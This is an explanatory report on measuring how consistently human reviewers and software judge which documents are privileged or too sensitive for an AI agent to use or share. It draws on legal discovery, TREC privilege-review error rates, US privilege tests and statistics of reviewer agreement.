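# How reliably AI models and people judge which documents are too sensitive to use or share

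## What is being judged, and how errors are counted

AI agents doing office work now search an organisation's shared drives, read its email and write documents for people inside and outside it. Some of what they find is sensitive, meaning that it would harm the organisation, or someone to whom the organisation owes a duty, if it reached the wrong people or was used in the wrong piece of work. An agent therefore needs a gate, a step that decides whether it may use or share a document. Gates for AI agents are too new to have much of a track record, but lawyers have done a closely related job for decades, and researchers have been measuring parts of it since the 1980s.

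Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to prepare a briefing that will go to a supplier before a contract renewal. The agent finds an email from the company's lawyer in a shared folder, among price lists and delivery records. The lawyer writes that the company would probably lose if it tried to enforce the late-delivery penalties in the current contract.

The agent must decide whether to use this email, which means letting it influence the work at all, and whether to pass it on by attaching, quoting or paraphrasing it. The answers can differ. A private note warning the manager not to rely on the penalties might be a good use of the email, while one sentence of it in the supplier's copy would give away the company's position. An agent may also be right to forward a personnel file to the head of HR but wrong to draw on that file for a briefing. Using the email can also reveal what it says.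 If the agent reads it and then drops the penalties from its list of open issues, the supplier may guess the advice without seeing a word of the email, and a gate that inspects only attachments and quotations would miss that.

Most organisations already have permission checks, which look like a gate. A permission check allows or refuses access based on a label or an access list that someone set earlier. In this example, it would let the lawyer's email through, because the folder is open to the whole team and nobody labelled the message.

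Permission checks can fail even when nobody has misjudged a document. The radio station WFMD reported that from 21 January a bug caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, to summarise emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Some of these emails carried confidentiality labels that should have made the assistant skip them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Microsoft deployed a fix and said the emails were ones the user had written, according to *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents. Because the software was ignoring labels that were already in place, a tester could have caught the fault with a few labelled messages.

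To judge whether a document is sensitive, a person or model reads it and forms an opinion about what it contains, who wrote it to whom, and what would happen if it got out. A sensitivity label is a stored opinion of the same kind. Two competent readers can disagree about a lawyer's email without there being a bug to fix, so an error rate can only be measured against the opinion of whichever person's judgement counts. Anyone who builds or approves a gate that holds back sensitive documents needs to know that rate.

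### How lawyers sort documents

In a civil lawsuit in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other. The side that holds the files must search them and hand over what fits the demand, a process called discovery. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) divides the work into stages. First, the requesting side writes a request without seeing the files. The two sides then meet to settle the scope.

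The producing side then collects its files, limiting them to certain people, dates and file types, and removes duplicates. Reviewers check whether the remaining documents are responsive, meaning that they fall within the other side's request. Lawyers check the responsive documents for privilege, a legal right to withhold certain documents, such as confidential requests for a lawyer's advice. The producing side gives the opponent the responsive documents that aren't privileged. It withholds the privileged ones but normally lists them in a privilege log, so the opponent knows they exist and can challenge the claim of privilege.

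The number of documents to review can be very large. When the US government sued several tobacco companies for racketeering, its staff searched 18 million White House emails with hand-built queries and found 200,000 that might be responsive. Twenty-five people then spent six months checking each one for responsiveness and privilege (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010, *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*).

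*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) describes a process in which a junior lawyer typically judges responsiveness and a senior, more expensive one judges privilege. A senior attorney above them must certify to the court that the response is as complete and correct as a reasonable effort in good faith can make it. Even where software does most of the sorting for responsiveness, firms often keep privilege review as a separate manual step because, as Oard and Webber note, attorneys may doubt that software can do it reliably.

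Lawyers generally judge an email and its attachments, called a document family, as a single item. One part can be hard to judge without the others. Oard and Webber give the example of a message that reads only "sure — let's do it!", which could be agreeing to murder or to lunch. An agent has the same problem when it finds a spreadsheet with no sign of the lawyer's email it came attached to. But judging the family as a unit could let one privileged paragraph keep forty harmless pages from being shared. Courts generally expect the producing side to black out the privileged part and hand over the rest.

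### Why there are measurements, and how far they carry over

Unlike many fields that handle confidential papers, legal discovery has published error rates, because an opponent who cannot see the files has every reason to doubt the search, and a judge may have to settle the dispute. The law requires only a reasonable effort, but somebody still has to show that the effort was reasonable, and lawyers' own impressions turned out to be a poor guide. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a collection of 40,000 documents that lawyers had searched as part of a case. The lawyers believed their queries would retrieve about 75% of the relevant evidence, but the queries actually retrieved about 20%.

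Courts eventually began to ask for evidence. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), one side screened its files for privilege with about seventy keywords and mistakenly handed over 165 privileged documents. Oard and colleagues recount that Judge Paul Grimm found its explanation too vague to save the privilege, because that side could not say how it had chosen or tested the keywords. Under this kind of scrutiny, researchers have to estimate how much a particular search of particular files missed, as an absolute figure with a margin of error, whereas a web search company mostly wants to know whether its new version beats the old one.

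The main source of such figures is the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 2006 its organisers wrote fictitious lawsuits, gave research groups and companies a real collection of documents to search, and scored the results. Because the collection stays the same, later teams can test new methods on it and compare their results with earlier ones.

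Scoring needs a reference reviewer, whom TREC calls the Topic Authority, whose judgements count as correct. TREC Legal Track's *TREC–2010 Legal Track Interactive Task Guidelines* (2010) models this person on the senior attorney who answers to the court. Other reviewers first judge a sample of the documents, following the reference reviewer's guidance. The competing teams can appeal against judgements they think are mistaken, and the reference reviewer makes the final decision. That decision takes into account legal strategy and tactics as well as the document's content, so a judgement is correct only for the particular client and case.

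An agent's situation differs from this in several ways, some of which make the legal figures look optimistic as a guide:

- **Recipients.** A discovery review prepares documents for one opponent. An agent may write to a supplier in the morning and the finance director after lunch, and the same email can be fine for one and damaging for the other.
- **The standard.** In the TREC exercise each request had one reference reviewer, and each team could take up to ten hours of that person's time to ask what was wanted. Few organisations have named such a person for their shared drives.
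- **The collection.** Discovery works on a fixed set of files, and its error rates usually ignore anything the collection filters threw out. An agent keeps meeting new files, of kinds nobody sampled.
- **The log.** A wrongly withheld document in a lawsuit leaves an entry that the opponent can contest. Unless the builder adds a log, an agent that wrongly skips a file leaves no trace of having done so.

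A larger gap is that discovery has produced evidence about sharing documents but almost none about using them. The producing side's lawyers may read everything their client holds, so whether they may use a document rarely comes up. Most of the evidence also concerns responsiveness, with much less on privilege. Still, reading a document and deciding whether to withhold it seems close enough to judging sensitivity that the two are worth comparing. Vinjumur suggests in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* that similar methods could serve any retrieval system that must withhold confidential documents even when they are relevant to the request. That proposal concerns only methods, and the error rates may differ.

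### Counting the errors

A gate can wrongly release a sensitive document (a miss, or false negative) or wrongly withhold a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive).

In this example, 44 of 1,000 documents are sensitive, so the prevalence, or share of documents that are sensitive, is 4.4%. That figure is realistic. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues estimated in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* that 4.4% of 455,449 email messages from the energy company Enron were privileged. The gate in the table is invented.

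| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 33 | 27 (wrongly withheld) | 60 |
| Gate lets through | 11 (wrongly released) | 929 | 940 |
| Total | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all sensitive documents that the gate catches, here 33 of 44, or 75%. Precision is the share of blocked documents that are sensitive, here 33 of 60, or 55%. Raising one tends to lower the other. A gate that blocks everything has perfect recall and a precision of 4.4%, while a gate that blocks only the most obvious case probably has perfect precision and a recall of about 2%. Many classifiers estimate the probability that each document is sensitive, and the builder chooses a point between those extremes by setting the probability above which the gate blocks. Researchers often combine recall and precision into one number, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two and equals 0.63 for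 this gate.

In the legal studies, recall usually refers to responsive documents, which the searcher wants to find and hand over. For a privilege review or a gate, it refers to documents that must be withheld. Low recall therefore means an incomplete handover in the first case and a leak in the second. Statisticians also call recall "sensitivity", which is easy to confuse with the sensitivity of the documents, and the formulas in Oard and Webber swap the labels "sensitivity" and "specificity".

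Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because so few of the documents are sensitive. The gate in the table is right on 962 documents, so it is 96.2% accurate. A gate that blocked nothing would be right about all 956 harmless documents and wrong about all 44 sensitive ones, making it 95.6% accurate. The gate in the table catches three quarters of the sensitive documents, yet its accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are. In a lawsuit, handing over a privileged document typically does more harm than handing over an irrelevant one.

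Another reassuring number is elusion, the e-discovery term for the share of released documents that are sensitive. For this gate it is 11 in 940, or about 1.2%. A vendor could truthfully report that nearly 99% of the documents the gate releases are harmless, even though it misses one sensitive document in four. Elusion is popular because it is easy to estimate by reading a sample of the released documents. But when sensitive documents are rare, elusion stays low even if the gate performs badly. Here it would be only 4.4% if the gate were switched off and every document released.

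Prevalence affects precision too. Suppose the same gate moves to a department where only 4 documents in 1,000 are sensitive, and it still catches three quarters of those and blocks 2.8% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 documents, it will catch 3 sensitive ones and wrongly block about 28 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 55% to roughly 10%. About nine in ten blocks are now false alarms, even though the gate's error rates haven't changed. A precision figure is therefore little help in predicting how a gate will perform elsewhere unless the prevalence is reported with it.

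The measures so far treat the reference reviewer's decisions as correct. The same table can instead show how far two reviewers agree, with one reviewer's decisions in the rows and the other's in the columns. Together, the two reviewers marked 71 different documents as sensitive, including 33 that both marked. Their raw agreement is 96.2%, but this figure can mislead in the same way as accuracy, because most of the agreement is on documents that are clearly not sensitive. Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, leaves those documents out. It divides the number of documents that both reviewers marked by the number that at least one of them marked, which gives 33 of 71, or 46%.

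Kappa, or Cohen's kappa in full, keeps all the documents but subtracts the agreement expected by chance. One reviewer marked 6.0% of the documents and the other 4.4%. Had they marked at random at those rates, they would both have marked 0.3% of the documents and both passed 89.9%, for a chance agreement of about 90.1%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond it:

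kappa = (0.962 − 0.901) / (1 − 0.901) ≈ 0.62

If one reviewer marked nothing and a colleague marked 44 documents, they would agree 95.6% of the time, but their overlap and kappa would both be zero.

Real reviewers produce the same pattern. In the 2010 TREC exercise, a review team read 662 messages twice to decide whether they answered a request about oil and gas spills. Cormack and colleagues found that the two readings matched on 96.2% of the messages, the same figure as in the invented table and the highest for any of that year's four topics. But the team judged that 35 messages answered the request on at least one reading, and only 11 of those on both. This 31% overlap was the lowest of the four topics.

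## Writing down what counts as sensitive

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they read carelessly, but also because they have different tests in mind. The builder's first task is therefore to write a rule that a person or a model can apply to a document. US law has three examples of such rules, which courts have been refining for decades. They are useful even to an organisation that never expects a lawsuit, because they show how hard a rule is to apply when the document lacks the deciding fact, as it often does.

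### Three legal tests

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about a legal matter on which the client wants professional advice, even if no lawsuit is expected. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, which summarises how courts treat requests for federal records, the privilege covers what the client tells the lawyer and the advice based on it, but generally not facts that the lawyer learned from someone else. The privilege protects the communication and not the underlying information, as GIR's *Privilege Know-How 2020* (2020) explains, so a client cannot make a fact secret by telling a lawyer about it. For example, a delivery log is still an ordinary business record after the purchasing manager has described it to a lawyer.

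A reader can often tell that a message discusses law, but whether it is privileged also depends on the people involved. A name in the address line doesn't show whether the person is a lawyer or was acting as one. Agarwal, Mingoia and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-House Counsel and the Attorney-Client Privilege* that attorneys also serve as business partners, human resources directors and tax strategists. Confidentiality depends on what the sender intended. A privilege rule reproduced by Open Casebook defines a confidential communication as one not meant for outsiders, except those who further the legal service or help transmit the message.

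Work-product protection covers material prepared for a current or expected lawsuit. Under *Rules of Civil Procedure Rule 26(b)(3)*, the author can be the party itself, its lawyer, a consultant or an insurer. An opponent can still obtain the material by showing that they substantially need it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. In *In re Grand Jury* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the usual "because of" test, which protects a document only if someone created it because of the prospect of litigation and would not otherwise have created it in much the same form.

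Judges decide that by considering why and when the author wrote the document and how likely a lawsuit was at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska (2010). In a 2018 case against the Memphis Zoo, listed in McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*, the court found that only the timing of a set of emails suggested they were preparation for litigation. The emails were meant to help managers decide whether to dismiss an employee, which is ordinary business. Moving a document into a litigation folder later doesn't protect it either, so a gate shouldn't rely heavily on the folder name.

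Only government agencies can claim the deliberative process privilege. To qualify, a document must be predecisional, meaning that it was produced before the agency's final decision, and deliberative, meaning that it was prepared to help the agency form its position. These definitions come from the Supreme Court's *United States Fish and Wildlife Service et al. v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021).

The case concerned draft opinions by staff at two wildlife agencies, who concluded in 2013 that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water would probably jeopardise protected species. Their superiors neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which later changed the rule. The Ninth Circuit found the drafts final because they represented the agencies' conclusion about the 2013 version. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the decision-makers had never settled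 on the view in the drafts, and a document isn't final just because nothing follows it. The label "draft" doesn't decide the question either, and the same text would have lost this protection if the superiors had adopted it as their final view.

Judges also look at who had authority and which way the document travelled. In a Department of Justice example from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, courts protected legal memos that staff sent up to reviewers, but not advice that the chief counsel's office sent out to field staff, even though that advice wasn't binding. A protected recommendation can lose its protection if the final decision-maker expressly adopts its reasoning.

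All three tests therefore depend on facts that a reader has to look up:

| Missing fact | Where it matters most | Where a gate might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone is a lawyer and was acting as one | Attorney-client privilege | Staff directory, list of outside law firms, register of legal matters |
| Whether anyone expected a lawsuit at the time | Work product | Demand letters, instructions to preserve evidence |
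| Whether a decision had been taken, and who could take it | Deliberative process | Minutes, approval records |
| Who else has received the text | Attorney-client privilege | Mail logs, sharing history |

Consistent with this, Vinjumur found that features describing the people involved were particularly important for privilege review. An agent that sees only the text of a file can't apply any of the three tests reliably, no matter how well it understands the text.

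### The general form

Lawyers' rules cover only some of what an organisation needs to protect. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more general account, contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She judges a movement of information mainly by whether it fits the norms of the setting the information came from, rather than by whether the information is "private" or "public" in itself. She describes each movement by five items: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Typical terms are "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" and "because the law requires it".

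When a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, the doctor may tell a specialist treating the patient, but telling the patient's employer would be a breach, even though the information is the same. The same applies to the lawyer's warning about the late-delivery penalties. The purchasing manager may pass it on to the finance director, but an agent that puts it in the supplier's briefing breaks the terms on which the lawyer gave it.

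Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity for personal information, but it extends fairly easily to company secrets if an organisation can count as the subject of the information. Attorney-client privilege fits the theory closely because it involves a client, a lawyer, a request for legal advice and a promise of confidence. Work-product protection fits less well because it depends more on why someone wrote the document than on where it went.

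The harder problem is that the theory depends on existing norms. An organisation may never have written its norms down, and it may have none for a new kind of information flow, such as software reading every folder to draft one briefing. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as a warning, then considers whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Somebody in the organisation has to make that judgement and write it into the rule, or the gate will end up setting the policy case by case.

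### One email, four rulings

Suppose the purchasing manager writes, "They've been late four times since March. Should we take the penalties out of their next invoice?" Each row below keeps the same words and gives the ruling a US court would probably make.

| What the manager did | Ruling | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sent it only to the company's lawyer, to learn whether the contract allows the deduction | Privileged | The manager was asking a lawyer for legal advice in confidence |
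| Sent it to the finance director and copied the lawyer for information | Not privileged | The manager wanted the answer from the finance director |
| Sent it to the lawyer for advice, then forwarded it to a friend at another company | Privilege probably lost | The friend had no part in the legal advice |
| Sent it to a lawyer who also helps run purchasing, wanting both a legal and a commercial opinion | Privileged if legal advice was the main purpose | What the manager mainly wanted |

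None of the four would likely count as work product, because the manager would have asked about the invoice whether or not anyone expected a lawsuit.

A gate that searches for lawyers' names can misjudge a message on which a lawyer is merely copied. If every message with a lawyer on it were privileged, companies could protect their business discussions by copying counsel. The Ninth Circuit raised a similar concern when it refused to widen the privilege, warning that companies would "add layers of lawyers to every business decision". But if the manager had copied the lawyer so that she could step in with legal advice, the ruling might change, even though the address line would be the same.

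For the forwarded email, the outsider's role matters more than their being an outsider. According to a ruling summarised by McGuireWoods, the privilege can cover a consultant who interprets information between client and lawyer, but not one who gives separate advice. So the manager could probably have sent the email to an accountant who was explaining the invoices to the lawyer. Even sharing information with a lawyer can forfeit the privilege, as in a 1997 case cited by GIR, where a client lost it because another attorney was present as a friend and possible character witness.

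The company might argue that the privilege belongs to it and that a purchasing manager had no authority to waive it. Even if a court rejected that argument, the supplier shouldn't see the email, because a document can be harmful to share even after it loses privilege. A gate that checked only for privilege would then wrongly release the email.

Courts word the test for mixed-purpose documents differently. In the Ninth Circuit case, a company and a law firm withheld documents from a criminal investigation, and the trial judge found that the documents were mainly about tax advice rather than legal advice. The company and the law firm asked the court to use the looser "because of" test from work-product law, but the appeals judges refused and required legal advice to be the primary purpose.

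The federal appeals court in Washington, DC had used a broader test in 2014, protecting a communication if legal advice was one of its significant purposes. It reasoned that finding a single main purpose can be impossible when two overlap. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in this test but left the question open, adding that the choice would matter only in truly close cases. A manager's request for legal and commercial advice in equal measure would be such a case, so the builder has to choose a test and write it down.

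### Turning the test into instructions

A working rule for legal advice could be quite short:

> Block the message if a lawyer, or someone assisting one, sent or received it in that role; if its main purpose was to get or give legal advice; and if everyone who has received it had a part in that advice. If the records don't show whether one of these conditions is met, mark the message "possibly privileged" and name the missing fact.

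The last sentence is probably the most useful, because it stops a reviewer from guessing and gives the next person something specific to look up. For the forwarded email, the organisation would need a separate rule on commercial information that states, in Nissenbaum's terms, who may receive it, from whom and on what conditions.

In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) wrote a comparable rule for language models, based on the deliberative process privilege. The model checks whether a sentence concerns an undecided issue, then whether it expresses an opinion or recommendation instead of a fact, and then draws a conclusion. The sentences came from Clinton White House files in which earlier researchers had labelled each sentence by whether it was "always deliberative, regardless of context". They gave that label to a suggestion that the reader announce a new child-care corps,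 but not to a report that up to 20,000 prisoners might be receiving benefits improperly.

That label gets around the missing-facts problem by marking only sentences that seem to need no context. This simplifies the test but departs from the law. The privilege also depends on facts outside the sentence, such as whether the decision-maker had already settled the matter or later expressly adopted the suggestion. Since 2016, it has also not applied to records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them. A model trained on such a label will probably learn to recognize what advice sounds like, which is useful but narrower than learning what an agency may withhold.

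**Who decides.** In the privilege topic of the TREC Legal Track, a document counted as privileged if it met the reference reviewer's definition, whether or not it answered another request. An organisation with several kinds of sensitive document on its shared drives may need several reference reviewers, perhaps the general counsel for legal advice and the head of HR for personnel files. If two people had equal authority over the same kind of document, reviewers would have no answer whenever those two disagreed.

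Someone who can define a category of sensitive documents may not have the authority to release documents from it. The attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, and the Department of Justice notes that the lawyer cannot waive it alone. A court can also overrule both the client and the lawyer. In the Ninth Circuit case, the company and law firm kept withholding documents after the trial judge ruled against them, and the judge held both in contempt.

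Whether to judge sensitivity by sentence, by document or by family of related documents depends partly on which legal protection applies. The deliberative process privilege generally doesn't protect facts, so an agency may have to separate a memo's factual passages from the opinions around them. Work-product protection also covers facts, and courts generally let an agency withhold the whole document. However, two appeals courts have required agencies to consider whether long documents contain separable parts that are not work product. Sentence-by-sentence review therefore suits a policy memo better than a lawyer's trial notes.

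At TREC in 2009, participants and reviewers were unsure how far they could use one part of a message when judging another. Under the 2010 guidelines, they were to judge the email and each attachment in the context of the whole message, and to count the whole message if any part qualified. If 100 emails have three attachments each, and four attachments on different emails are sensitive, prevalence is 1% when the unit is the document and 4% when it is the family (an email with its attachments). Error rates measured on different units therefore aren't comparable.

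An agent often passes on a single paraphrased sentence, which is smaller than anything a family-level review would consider. It probably makes sense to judge each document alongside the rest of its family and record which passages caused the block. The gate can then check a paraphrase against those passages without withholding the rest of the family.

**"Sensitive" or "possibly sensitive".** Reviewers can be asked to mark only documents that meet the full test for sensitivity, or to include any that might meet it once someone has looked up the missing facts. The broader target suits a first reader who has only the text, and the TREC runs that used it had better recall.

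It also produces false alarms by design. Suppose 120 of 1,000 documents are possibly privileged and 44 of those are actually privileged. A gate that blocks exactly those 120 has perfect recall when scored against the narrow target, but only 37% precision. That may be acceptable if a person then resolves the doubtful cases, but otherwise every message with a copied lawyer stays blocked. If builders train a gate on broad labels, they should not mistake its low precision against narrow labels for poor judgement.

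### Harmless documents that become sensitive together

Documents that a rule allows individually can reveal something sensitive when read together. For example, the supplier's briefing might include an order forecast that ends in June, a warehouse plan with new pallet sizes and a calendar showing a visit to a rival's factory. None of them is secret, but a supplier who reads all three may work out that the company is about to switch suppliers.

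Agencies have a similar problem with drafts of documents that they later publish. In a 1999 case described by the Department of Justice, a court let a federal health agency withhold a draft survey on indoor air quality, because a careful reader could have worked out what the agency had changed by comparing the draft with other versions.

Courts have been less receptive to the idea that a selection of documents is itself confidential. FindLaw's *Are The Documents Of A Corporate Defendant Plaintiff’s Work Product?* discusses plaintiffs' lawyers who objected to producing a defendant company's own internal documents, which they had gathered from other sources. The dispute was partly about whether the selection would reveal the lawyers' thinking. The defendants replied that they couldn't infer much without seeing the larger pool the lawyers had chosen from. The article calls the rulings against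 the lawyers better reasoned.

The defendants' argument also applies to an agent's briefing, because what a combination of files reveals depends on what the recipient already knows. A gate that clears files one at a time can't account for this. The organisation can have the gate check the finished briefing as a new document, using the recipient's name and a record of what they have already received, but that record won't include what the supplier has heard from the rival.

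## Measuring how far human reviewers agree

An organisation with a written rule can test how consistently people apply it by having two of them judge the same documents separately. The result also matters for software, because builders train and test gates on people's decisions. According to Vinjumur, the only shared public test of privilege review as of 2018 was the one TREC ran in 2010 on Enron's email.

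### The 2010 privilege exercise

The organisers asked for every message that Enron could withhold as privileged or as work product. The 455,449 messages and their roughly 230,000 attachments were too many to read, so the organisers drew a sample of 6,766 messages for a commercial review firm to judge. Michael Geske, a senior attorney, was the reference reviewer. The firm's staff had a briefing call with him and could email him questions.

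From this sample, Cormack and colleagues estimated that 20,176 messages were privileged, or 4.4%, the figure used in earlier examples. Their margin of error, 4.0% to 4.8%, accounts only for chance in which messages were sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes.

To measure consistency, the organisers slipped 703 of the messages into the review set a second time. The two readings matched on 612 (87.1%). But the firm marked 146 messages as privileged on at least one reading and only 55 on both, an overlap of 37.7%. Treating one reading as correct gives the other an F1 of about 0.55. Kappa is between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how the 91 conflicts divided between the readings.

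The same firm did both readings under the same guidance, and the same person may sometimes have done both. Two separate firms would probably have agreed less. The 703 messages also had a far higher proportion of privileged material than the whole collection, so the 37.7% does not apply to Enron's email in general.

### How often the reference reviewer disagreed

Geske then reread 536 of the sampled messages without knowing what the firm had decided. Competing teams had appealed against the firm's decision on 237 of them, and the firm's two readings conflicted on another 76. The organisers picked the remaining 223 at random from several groups of messages.

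Vinjumur analysed those 223. The firm had called 161 of them not privileged, and Geske reversed 31 of those decisions (19%). It had called the other 62 privileged, and he reversed 20 of those (32%). The difference was statistically significant, so within this subsample the firm's "privileged" calls were less reliable than its "not privileged" calls.

The 19% can't be read as the share of Enron's "not privileged" messages that were really privileged, because the organisers sampled some groups of messages more heavily than others. They had sorted the collection into groups, called strata, according to which of the competing entries had flagged each message. They sampled about 6.1% of the 57,216 messages that at least one entry had flagged, but only 0.8% of the 398,233 that none had. This was a sensible use of reviewers' time, since about three quarters of the estimated privileged messages were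 among the flagged ones. But each flagged message in the sample stands for about 16 in the collection and each unflagged one for about 122, so anyone estimating a collection-wide rate has to weight the messages accordingly.

The figure of 31 in 161 (19%) is not weighted in this way. At least 158 of the 223 messages came from the flagged strata, which hold only 13% of the collection, and Geske reversed 47 of those 158 decisions. He also reread 40 messages from the unflagged stratum that the firm had called not privileged, and reversed two of those decisions. If the firm had been wrong about 19% of all the messages it would have cleared, it would have missed more than 80,000 privileged messages, four times the estimated total.

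Two in 40 isn't especially reassuring either. If 5% of the unflagged messages were privileged, that would add about 20,000 and double the estimate for the whole collection. Forty messages are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 15%. But the organisers corrected only the messages that Geske reread and kept the firm's label on the other 92% of the sample. The 4.4% is therefore less certain than its margin of error suggests, and so are the recall figures that depend on it.

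Geske's decisions may have depended on how the documents were presented to him. He reversed 37% of the decisions that teams appealed, not much more than the 29% he reversed among messages that nobody had appealed. In earlier years, teams had explained their appeals in writing, and reference reviewers often reversed more than 70% of the appealed decisions. Cormack and colleagues suggest that, without those notes, a reference reviewer may sometimes have overlooked the detail that mattered. The notes could also have swayed the reviewers, which is partly why the organisers dropped them. A reasonable compromise for an organisation settling its own disputes might be to point the reference reviewer to the relevant passage without revealing earlier decisions.

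### Five attempts to match the reference reviewer

Two teams tried to find all the privileged messages, using people and software together. A joint team from Backstop and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb submitted four sets of results, called runs. In two it looked for messages that were actually privileged, and in the other two for anything potentially privileged. Integreon, a discovery company, submitted one run.

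| Team and target | Used links between emails and attachments | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary–Backstop, potentially privileged | No | 54,927 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Cleary–Backstop, potentially privileged | Yes | 42,560 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Cleary–Backstop, privileged | No | 13,737 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Cleary–Backstop, privileged | Yes | 12,554 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Integreon, privileged | Not stated | 2,961 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

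Even the run with the highest recall missed more than a quarter of the privileged messages, and nearly three quarters of the messages it flagged were not privileged. About half of the messages Integreon flagged were privileged, but it missed 93% of the privileged messages.

The broad target did surprisingly well. When the Cleary–Backstop team used the links between emails and attachments, widening the target tripled recall, while precision fell only from 0.33 to 0.30. The narrow runs evidently weren't much better at separating privileged messages from harmless ones, and mostly flagged fewer of both.

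Integreon spent 325 minutes consulting Geske but reported reading only 25 documents by hand, while Cleary–Backstop spent 125 minutes and read 1,500. Across all 22 runs on that year's four topics, the number of documents a team read correlated strongly with F1 (0.72), but time spent with the reference reviewer showed no clear relationship. More capable teams may have read more documents, but the pattern also fits the idea that people learn a definition of privilege much better by applying it to documents than by discussing it.

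### What happens when experts judge

The low overlap may be partly due to the firm's staff reading quickly and for free. Smaller studies of specialists suggest that expertise reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

Vinjumur recruited six lawyers, including two senior attorneys with long experience of privilege review. Each lawyer spent half an hour judging Enron emails on a plain screen and half an hour on a different set with a prototype that highlighted possible clues. As in a real privilege review, all the emails were relevant to a request for documents, in this case one about lobbying.

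Both senior attorneys reached a decision on 89 document families. They agreed that 15 were privileged and 62 were not, and they split on the other 12. Their overlap was therefore 56%, or 15 of the 27 families that at least one of them called privileged. Vinjumur reports a kappa of 0.68, but the dissertation's table of jointly decided families yields about 0.63. The figures differ because Vinjumur puts chance agreement at 0.57, while the table implies 0.64.

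These figures leave out 19 families on which one or both attorneys chose "no decision". One attorney left nearly all of these undecided, and the other marked six of them as privileged. If the organisation released whatever a reviewer couldn't decide, the overlap would fall to 45%. Measures of agreement should therefore include undecided documents, counting them as released or withheld according to what the organisation would do with them.

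The prototype labelled people with their job title or type of organisation, and shaded the names of those who often took part in privileged exchanges. It also coloured suspicious words and plotted dates. Vinjumur could score four lawyers using one senior attorney's judgments as the reference. All four had significantly higher recall with the prototype, but three had significantly lower precision, and they worked no faster. When Vinjumur used the other senior attorney as the reference, recall rose significantly for only one lawyer out of four.

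Five of the six lawyers found the labels on people the most useful feature, but the study can't show how much the labels helped. Every lawyer saw one set of emails with the prototype and the other set without it, so differences between the two sets may explain part of the result. The senior attorney whose answers served as the reference had also seen the highlights, which may have led everyone towards the same answers. Still, adding job titles from a staff directory takes little effort, and someone building a review tool who cares most about missed documents would probably want to try it.

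Reviewers sometimes disagree about the rule rather than the document. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020) compared two attorneys, both experts in freedom-of-information law, who looked for deliberative material in Clinton White House files. Of 447 paragraphs, both attorneys marked 160 as deliberative and they disagreed on 75, for an overlap of 68% and a kappa of 0.67.

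One attorney marked 69 paragraphs that the other had cleared, while the reverse happened only six times. When the two met, they found that many of these paragraphs came from talking points for officials' public appearances, and courts disagree about whether the privilege covers those. They then agreed on every paragraph, mostly because the attorney who had cleared more of them changed 58 decisions.

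Careless mistakes would probably have split more evenly, so a lopsided split is a useful sign that two reviewers are applying different rules. Deciding at the start how to treat talking points would have prevented many of these disagreements. In other ways, the exercise was easier than ordinary work. The attorneys treated every document as a draft and ignored whether releasing it would cause foreseeable harm, which the law has required agencies to consider since 2016. They had also chosen files with a lot of deliberative material.

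A single expert with a settled rule is more consistent, but not completely consistent. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, sorted 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration, deciding among other things which to open to the public and which to restrict. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reports that he judged 2,798 of the emails again at least two years later, without seeing his earlier decisions.

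His two sets of "restricted" decisions overlapped by 64.2%. Unlike the TREC figure, this one is weighted to represent the whole collection. Of the emails he would have restricted on at least one reading, he would have restricted more than a third only once. He was more consistent about which emails he had to preserve because of the Virginia Tech shooting (80.6%) and slightly less consistent about which emails counted as archival records (60.2%).

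Two months after the second reading, Christman judged the 901 emails on which he had contradicted himself, again without seeing his earlier answers. If his third decisions are correct, his original review had caught 98% of the emails that needed restricting, and 75% of his restrictions were justified. These figures are among the best for a human reviewer in any of these studies, but they are probably somewhat too high. Nobody checked the emails on which his first two readings agreed, so a mistake he made both times counts as a correct answer.

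After the third round, he called it "a challenging review". This suggests that many of the contradictions involved hard cases rather than typing errors that a second look would have caught.

### What a low overlap means

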